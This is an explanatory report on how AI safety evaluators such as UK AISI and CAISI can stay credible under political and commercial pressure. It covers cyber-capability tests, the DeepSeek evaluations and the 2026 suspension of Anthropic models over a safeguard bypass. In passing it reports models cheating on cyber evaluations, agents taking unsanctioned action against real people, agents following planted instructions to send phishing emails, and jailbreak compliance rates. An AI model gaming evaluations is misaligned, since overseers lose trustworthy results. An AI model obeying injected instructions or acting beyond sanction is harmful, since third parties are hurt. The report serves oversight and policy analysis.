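# Keeping AI safety evaluators credible when their findings decide whether a model may be released

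## What AI evaluation bodies do and where pressure reaches them

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm, or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators may have a model try to break into a computer network, ask it for help with a dangerous pathogen, try to persuade it to comply with requests it has refused, or check whether it deceives the people supervising it. They then write up the results. Most evaluations are of frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, which people understand least because they are new.

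Governments, non-profits and commercial firms all do AI safety testing. The United Kingdom has its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has CAISI, which the government set up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. METR and Apollo Research are non-profits, while Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells AI assurance. The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that dedicated safety evaluation probably has a few hundred full-time staff, with 21 to 50 people at METR and over 100 technical staff at UK AISI. Several of the paper's writers work for evaluators, so they know the field from inside but also have an interest in its growth. The paper uses "evaluation" for measuring what a system does and "audit" for a broader, systematic examination of a company's systems, records and claims against evidence and standards.

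### One test and its report

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a fair example of what evaluators publish. It describes how AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Staff began with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

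Those exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute had also built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The staff estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network had no active defenders, though, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The institute advised organisations on security updates and access controls, but did not say whether Anthropic should release the model.

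### From test to consequence

An AI evaluation affects the market through six steps. Evaluators get access to the model, choose their tests, obtain a result and report it. Someone then decides how to respond, and the release goes ahead, changes or stops. People with a stake in the outcome can put pressure on any of these steps, and they attract the least notice at the early ones.

Pressure can reach an evaluator before any evaluation starts, through its mandate. A minister or legislature usually writes a public body's mandate, and a contract sets a private evaluator's. If the mandate leaves out a danger, the evaluator won't produce awkward findings about it.

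Developers mostly control evaluators' access to their models. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could only send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary user can, and could not see the model's internal workings. Test periods rarely exceeded a few weeks and often lasted only days. Because developers take part voluntarily, an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to avoid findings that would damage the relationship, even if the developer makes no threat. It is very hard for outsiders to know how often evaluators soften a report for this reason.

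*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run it. In a 2025 exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. The paper does not record Kenya running any models. It also examines twelve African evaluation projects and finds that design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. This finding follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires the ability to run and repeat tests, but an evaluator with a good test and no means of running it still depends on whoever has the means.

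An evaluator's budget can affect its findings even when the evaluator is honest. UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on its simulated attacks, and performance was still improving at that limit. An evaluator with a tenth of the budget would probably have reported a weaker attacker. Rival firms also have an interest in the choice of tests, since they benefit when a competitor fails one. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems. Campaigners press for tests of the risks that worry them.

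Deadlines and career interests can affect an evaluation's result. Someone has to judge whether 3 successes in 10 is alarming, often close to a launch date. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and compare it to aviation, where the US regulator let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of those employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Outside evaluators do not answer to a developer's managers, but many of the available experts hold shares in AI companies, and the field is so small that an evaluator's next employer may well be a company whose model they are testing now.

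Pressure can also come through control of publication. Private evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, and developers sometimes mention outside testers without naming them. In a public body, officials control publication. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Officials who can appoint and remove the head of an institute can also influence every later report without editing it.

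The developer still mainly decides whether to release a model. Evaluations often lead to fixes, and UK AISI and CAISI have both found problems before release that developers then fixed. A developer might also restrict who can use the model, postpone its release or drop it. Ministers and campaigners can try to influence that decision too, regardless of what the evaluator reported.

### How much a finding weighs

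Pressure on evaluators grows as more depends on their findings. Readers are free to ignore a published opinion, such as the Mythos Preview evaluation.

A voluntary commitment carries somewhat more weight, because a developer that breaks a public promise at least loses face. In September 2026, six companies signed White House commitments on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the commitments as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31.

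When the law requires an assessment, the developer must take part but still decides whether to release the model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois law includes yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). A gate is stricter than any of these, because the product cannot go on sale or stay in use without a favourable verdict. New medicines in the United States must pass one.

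A review can influence a release even when the reviewer has no legal power to block it. President Trump's June 2026 order created a review of frontier models before release but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed among the open questions whether the review was truly voluntary. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not release it, so outsiders cannot check its terms. A developer that expects trouble if it launches against the government's wishes will treat a voluntary review as one it must pass. Insurers and government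 buyers can have a similar effect. If they insist on a clean audit, an auditor's unfavorable opinion closes off part of the market to the developer.

### Two errors, and who fears which

An evaluator can clear a dangerous model or block a safe one. With a given test, guarding more against one error makes the other more likely, so reducing both requires a better test.

Honest people can read the same report and disagree about release because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Let p be the probability, on the evidence, that a model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and B the harm from blocking a safe one. The expected harm is p × H for releasing and (1 − p) × B for blocking, so blocking does less expected harm when p is greater than B / (B + H). Someone who thinks H is nine times B should block at any probability above 10%, while someone who thinks they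 are equal should block only above 50%. If both read the report correctly and put the probability at 30%, the first will want to block the model and the second will want to release it.

A wrongful block directly harms developers, who lose sales and fall behind competitors. It also harms customers who would have benefited, though few of them will ever know it. The public and safety campaigners have more to fear from a wrongful clearance, and so, usually, does the evaluator, whose name is on the verdict when something goes wrong. US law required drugs to be approved before sale only after a medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Ministers can fear either error, depending on whether an accident or a lost technological lead looks more likely to end their careers. Rivals' interests are mixed, because they gain from a competitor's delay but one bad accident can set back a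 whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power.

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, FedScoop reported. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December. At that rate, about $137 million a day, OpenAI takes in the equivalent of CAISI's annual funding in about an hour and three quarters.

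This comparison shows the size of the stakes but not the cost of a delay, because a company that holds back a new model still sells its old ones. If, for illustration, a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 5%, a 30-day delay would put off about $205 million in sales, compared with total revenue of $4.1 billion over the same period. The loss could be smaller, because some of those sales would arrive later anyway and revenue is not profit. It could also be larger, because customers who leave for a rival during the delay may never return. The true figure depends on the model and the state of competition. The developer is best placed to estimate it, but is also best placed to exaggerate it.

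### Where science ends and policy begins

Choosing the threshold in that arithmetic takes scientific knowledge, but no experiment can settle it. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff examined how science and policy mix in the work of scientists who advise US federal agencies. She calls their work "regulatory science", meaning science done to support public decisions. It has to meet standards of evidence as well as standards about what society ought to accept. Jasanoff wrote in a later summary, *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, that this helps explain why it is open to attack from both scientists and politicians. She also argued that advisers and officials draw the line between science and policy as they give and take advice, rather than starting with a ready-made one.

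Each side draws the line between science and policy where it suits them. In a paper on disputes over cancer-causing substances, Jasanoff described how the parties tried to win the right to interpret the science by arguing over whether a question belonged to science at all, how assessing a risk differed from managing it, and what peer review meant. An AI developer with a bad result can likewise call it a policy judgement, and a minister who wants to avoid blame can say that the scientists decided. Evaluators draw the line too. "Our job is to cut through speculation with rigorous science," said Jade Leung, who was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute*.

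None of this makes results negotiable, because whether Mythos Preview completed the 32 steps is a matter of fact. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. People can dispute the decision to test it on an undefended network and what that success rate should mean for a release.

### Credibility and four protections

An evaluator is credible when outsiders have reasons to believe a verdict they cannot check themselves. Credibility differs from accuracy, which is whether the verdict is right, and from independence, which Adan and colleagues define as freedom to judge and to report without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the means of testing. A developer's own engineers, with full access, may reach the most accurate finding and still convince nobody. A wholly independent evaluator may still be wrong. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all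 of its cyber capability evaluations, a problem that no funding rule would fix. Candour can help an evaluator's credibility even when the news is bad. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents in one of the institute's own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Bodies whose verdicts carry weight have relied mainly on four protections:

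- Procedural transparency means publishing how a verdict came about, including methods, evidence, votes, dissent and reasons. AI evaluators cannot publish everything, because a developer could train its next model on the test.
- Membership rules govern who may sit on or lead a body, how they get there and on what grounds anyone can remove them. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, but they concede that long ones could prove too restrictive with so few experts about.
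- Funding independence means that neither the examined party nor an interested official can reward or punish a verdict with money. A fixed fee does not achieve this if the developer also picks who gets the next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign auditors instead, with industry fees paying for the system.
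- Peer review is criticism of a draft finding by qualified people who did not write it, with recorded answers. METR did something close to this when it examined Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It saw an unredacted version, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

Someone still has to check the evaluators. Jasanoff (2013), in *Watching the Watchers*, raised this problem about science advisers, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised it about AI auditors, though Desai heads a firm that sells such audits and so is not a neutral party. The four protections apply to the evaluator, its money and its report. None of them obliges a developer to hand over a model, or to do so early enough for a proper test, so that obligation has to come from a contract or a law.

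## The American government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. NIST, the federal measurement laboratory, writes technical standards with industry and has no power to keep a product off the market. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House called NIST "a trusted and impartial leader" in standards work. That reputation was a good reason to put AI testing there, although NIST had earned it mostly by working with companies rather than ruling against them.

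The institute had to ask companies for access to their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) listed these agreements among the achievements of the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency or cover every frontier developer. The institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on one model from each company in late 2024, but nothing required them to. Google, Microsoft and xAI later signed agreements too. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI has since removed the details of those three agreements from its website.

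President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Kelly left two weeks later. NIST's director had already gone, so both bodies lacked permanent leaders while people feared layoffs (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation.

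The center kept its job of testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also made it industry's main point of contact in government and asked it to resist foreign regulation that would burden American companies. It's awkward for one small office to examine American products and also defend them abroad.

In the autumn of 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), and the center took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

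None of this needed a vote in Congress, because no law had created the center. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill to write it into law and thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, ten times what it gets, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Without such a law, the center relies on its yearly appropriation and whatever authority the Commerce Secretary gives it. It cannot make a developer hand over a model, it has no statutory duty to publish, and its director has no fixed term.

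### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI's best-known public work concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. In September 2025 the center published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff ran the DeepSeek models on the center's own servers and tested all seven models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

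The American models did better at software engineering and hacking tasks, and they were much harder to misuse or hijack. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. In another test, staff planted hostile instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for a user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware inside the simulation. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's answers repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models' answers did.

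The obvious complaint is that CAISI evaluated Chinese models for political reasons, and the government's own documents support it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Republican senator Ted Budd praised the work on similar grounds in *CAISI Letter* (2026), crediting the center with publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones, most recently in a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and with helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Money was also at stake, because by July 2026 American companies were increasingly buying Chinese models, which were cheaper, and the administration was reportedly debating whether to restrict them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in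 a year*.

There is also an innocent explanation, which is that CAISI needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw their cooperation. A fair test can still produce correct results even if a politician chose the model. Outsiders can also download the same models and try to reproduce the figures, which they can't do with most of the center's work. The selection still matters, because buyers see detailed public criticism of Chinese products while American developers mostly hear about their flaws in private, and this gives buyers a lopsided picture of the market.

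### A director for four days

Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024, was due to become the center's director in April 2026 but lasted four days. Hansen, of the trade site MeriTalk, cited a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration in court over limits on military use of its models. A Commerce Department official gave a milder account, telling The Daily Signal that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

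A recent job at a company one is about to examine is a real conflict of interest, and a strict evaluator might well have rejected Burns for it. But federal ethics rules already generally keep officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year, and they forbid work on matters in which the official has a financial stake. Stepping aside from every Anthropic evaluation would have been inconvenient for a CAISI director, since Anthropic makes some of the most capable models, but the rule would have been known and would have applied equally to people from every developer. Instead, the White House reportedly discovered after the appointment that Burns had worked for a company it disliked, and the department never published a standard that future candidates could use to judge whether they were eligible. Khanna (2026), in a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House committee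 on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that many people blamed hostility to Anthropic.

Chris Fall took the post instead. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, he was already advising Commerce's deputy secretary, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term before working at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government.

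### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns defending government networks. Section 3 sets up a new way to examine frontier models but does not mention CAISI.

The order gives the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. They had 60 days to build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as one. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the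 government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure, and the public may wait longer than the 30 days.

Developers take part voluntarily. The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, but the Secretary has no other say. The classified tests cover only hacking, not other dangers such as help with biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would have gaps if big developers stayed out, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if 30 days proved too short. It also noted that the order provided no new money.

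The NSA's director makes the final decision, in consultation with other officials. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether that decision covers the threshold, the classification of each model or both, but critics have read it as both. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that one official sets the standard and then judges models against it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. An error in the benchmark would affect every verdict based on it. For example, if the test overlooked a kind of attack, a model that was very good at it would pass, and the people best placed to notice the gap would be those who wrote the test.

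Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because no public ones exist. Liu accepts that the proposal would add time and cost. It would also make assessors more independent of developers than of the government, since several of these centers depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Still, a second team of specialists could find an error that the first had missed, even if the department funded both.

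### The halt to public reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* gives the details. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models for the government's own use. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

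Part of the security argument is sound. Criminals can use a report that a model can take over a corporate network to decide which model to obtain, and a hostile government can use a published test to learn what American examiners can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, strongly opposes the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from learning what it can detect. These are reasons to withhold the test and the details of successful attacks.

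They don't justify halting all public reports. The British institute published its results on Mythos Preview without including instructions for an attack, and a finding that a chatbot repeats propaganda doesn't help an attacker. Hickok also points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Congress and the GAO could have seen the results without exposing them to criminals.

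Members of both parties objected. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, Budd asked that CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings helped other researchers. Budd sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department officially ran the center. Khanna wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to ask about the missing leadership and the end of published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026), Khanna was relying on reporting that the center's latest work no longer covered content manipulation. That suggests the halt may not have been total, or may have eased for some subjects. Either way, it had affected findings that Trump's own action plan had asked for.

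NIST itself still intended to test AI in public. In late July it announced a platform for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Fall had left by then. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on July 20, three months after the appointment and only a month after Fall had been leading technical meetings in Washington during the dispute over two Anthropic models. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, though the department's April announcement had introduced Fall simply as the center's next director. The official also said a new director would follow within weeks, but the center still had no permanent director in November.

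### A lawsuit, and a new chain of command

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the White House's still-secret testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency does not hand them over. Hale (2026) reported the case on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with the group's suspicion that officials could use secret tests to cover up corruption or manipulation of AI. No evidence of that has come out. In September the administration reached an agreement with the group about the records. Cairncross's office later wrote that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

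Properly classified material is exempt from the Act, so the group could probably never have obtained the benchmark. The framework is different because it contains the terms on which companies deal with the government. If a developer postpones a launch after a government review, outsiders without access to those terms cannot tell whether the developer followed an agreed procedure or gave in to an official's private request.

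According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited in about April to co-manage the center. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News cited two former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources in both stories are anonymous, but one of The Information's was a White House official defending the move, so there is little reason to doubt it was under way.

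The defence was that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had left the center too far from where the White House makes AI decisions. That fairly describes what happened in June, when Trump's order gave the most important testing to three other agencies. With about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the center could use influential supporters. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the White House might bring it prominence and money, and Kratsios had told Congress in January that it would benefit from more resources.

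But the White House was itself unsettled. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent quarrelling in June over who should lead on AI, while advisers with technical knowledge were leaving. Cairncross had also helped to order the publication halt, so the center's staff would now answer to someone who had already acted to keep their findings from the public. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down results to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but so little is published that outsiders could not detect a softened finding, and honest staff cannot prove that nobody interfered with their work.

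### Protections on paper

CAISI was best protected against pressure from the companies it tested. Congress funded it, so no developer could reward a favorable report with a bigger contract. OpenAI even asked for the center to be strengthened. Federal ethics rules limited staff's dealings with shares and former employers. But developers could still refuse access.

CAISI had much less protection from its own government. The DeepSeek report showed that it could publish its methods and numbers, but this was only a custom, and an instruction could stop it. No rule set the director's qualifications or the grounds for removal. NIST invited public comments on the center's draft guidance for developers, which is a kind of peer review, but nothing required similar review of the center's verdicts on particular models or of the NSA's under the June order.

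Making CAISI a permanent part of NIST, as Obernolte has suggested, would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself prevent another four-day directorship or another order to keep quiet. To prevent those, Congress would have to pass a law that gives the director a fixed term, limits the grounds for removal and requires CAISI to publish at least a summary of each evaluation, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

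## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made government review of new models voluntary, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. It used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known US use of such controls on a particular frontier model.

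Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, so the case for selling it depended on its safeguards, which were meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

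Amazon researchers then reported that a safeguard could be bypassed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide. On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

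### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment that sell to China, and it normally keeps them private, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

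*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's licence requirement went beyond those countries to cover every foreign person in the world.

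The licence requirement also covered foreigners in the United States, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian on a work visa in California use Fable 5, and to let many of its own engineers use it. A website can usually estimate which country a user is in, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because of this, and because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, the company cut off everyone. Officials had already asked Anthropic, without success, to take the models down, and they got that result through export law.

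The legal basis for this is doubtful. Fable 5 never left Anthropic's servers; users sent it requests and received answers. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nonetheless finds the authority plausible, since a model's answers might count as controlled technical information. That argument would better support controlling dangerous answers than cutting off all foreign use. No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

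### The dispute over the finding

Anthropic called the finding narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including some from other developers, could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had given her the report, though, and most people who wanted to judge it had no copy.

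Trump adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account, which Tom's Hardware covered in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". A source close to Anthropic denied to Fox Business that the company had ever refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The two sides also disagree about the timing. An official told Axios that talks had gone on for hours early on Friday, while an Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

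Independent testing gave some reason to worry about the safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the team at UK AISI that attacks models to find their weaknesses, wrote on June 9 that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass, which would work for a wide range of harmful requests (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic said in a statement that nobody had yet found a universal bypass, and named UK AISI among its testers. Both claims can be true, but anyone who read only Anthropic's would have been more reassured than UK AISI's results warranted. It is unclear whether those results influenced the directive.

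Officials also had concerns unrelated to Amazon. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had given Mythos access to a South Korean telecommunications company that the government suspected of ties to China. If this was the main reason for the order, two weeks of public debate focused on the wrong issue.

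Many people suspected revenge instead. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. In August a judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, as NPR reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. An appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). Neither ruling concerns Commerce's motives in June. Commerce didn't publish a reason, which would have been its best answer to the suspicion.

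### Amazon as investor and competitor

Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic. In April, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud services, according to an Amazon release quoted in TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban*. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic in AI, and *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the shutdown as the result of a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary.

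These interests affect Amazon's credibility in opposite ways. An investor that reports a fault in its own investment is more believable than most accusers because it stands to lose money, while a competitor stands to gain from reporting the same fault. Amazon probably had more to lose than to gain from lasting damage to Anthropic, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that other developers' models were a concern too. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Amazon still wasn't a neutral party, and outsiders don't know whether it ran the tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked.

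An evaluator with no stake in either company can repeat Amazon's test to find out whether the bypass works and how much it matters, so nobody has to trust Amazon's motives. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, suggested to a House committee in July that something like this had happened. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When pressed on who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. CAISI would have had about a day between Jassy's call and the letter to check Amazon's claim. It may have had earlier results to draw on, since the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but no evaluation from before the directive is public.

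### "Extraordinarily strong"

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the bypass in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. It also said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

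The public learned of this verdict from Anthropic, the company CAISI had examined. CAISI was under instructions not to publish its assessments, so its researchers couldn't easily add a caveat or correct a misreading. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to publicize a favorable verdict. There is no sign that it misquoted anyone, but readers could not tell what CAISI had tested, for how long, or whether it had found anything less favorable.

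The words "extraordinarily strong" may not be CAISI's. Anthropic used them without quotation marks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, in Infosecurity Magazine, added the quotation marks and reported that CAISI's researchers had "described" the new safeguards that way. The article thus presented a company's paraphrase as a government quotation and left out the old safeguards.

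The old safeguards matter most because they were in place when Commerce acted. If CAISI thought they were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why the same department suspended the model because of them. CAISI may have judged them strong overall but found one serious weakness, or Anthropic may have applied praise meant for the new version to the old one. CAISI could have cleared this up with a one-page summary that gave hackers no help.

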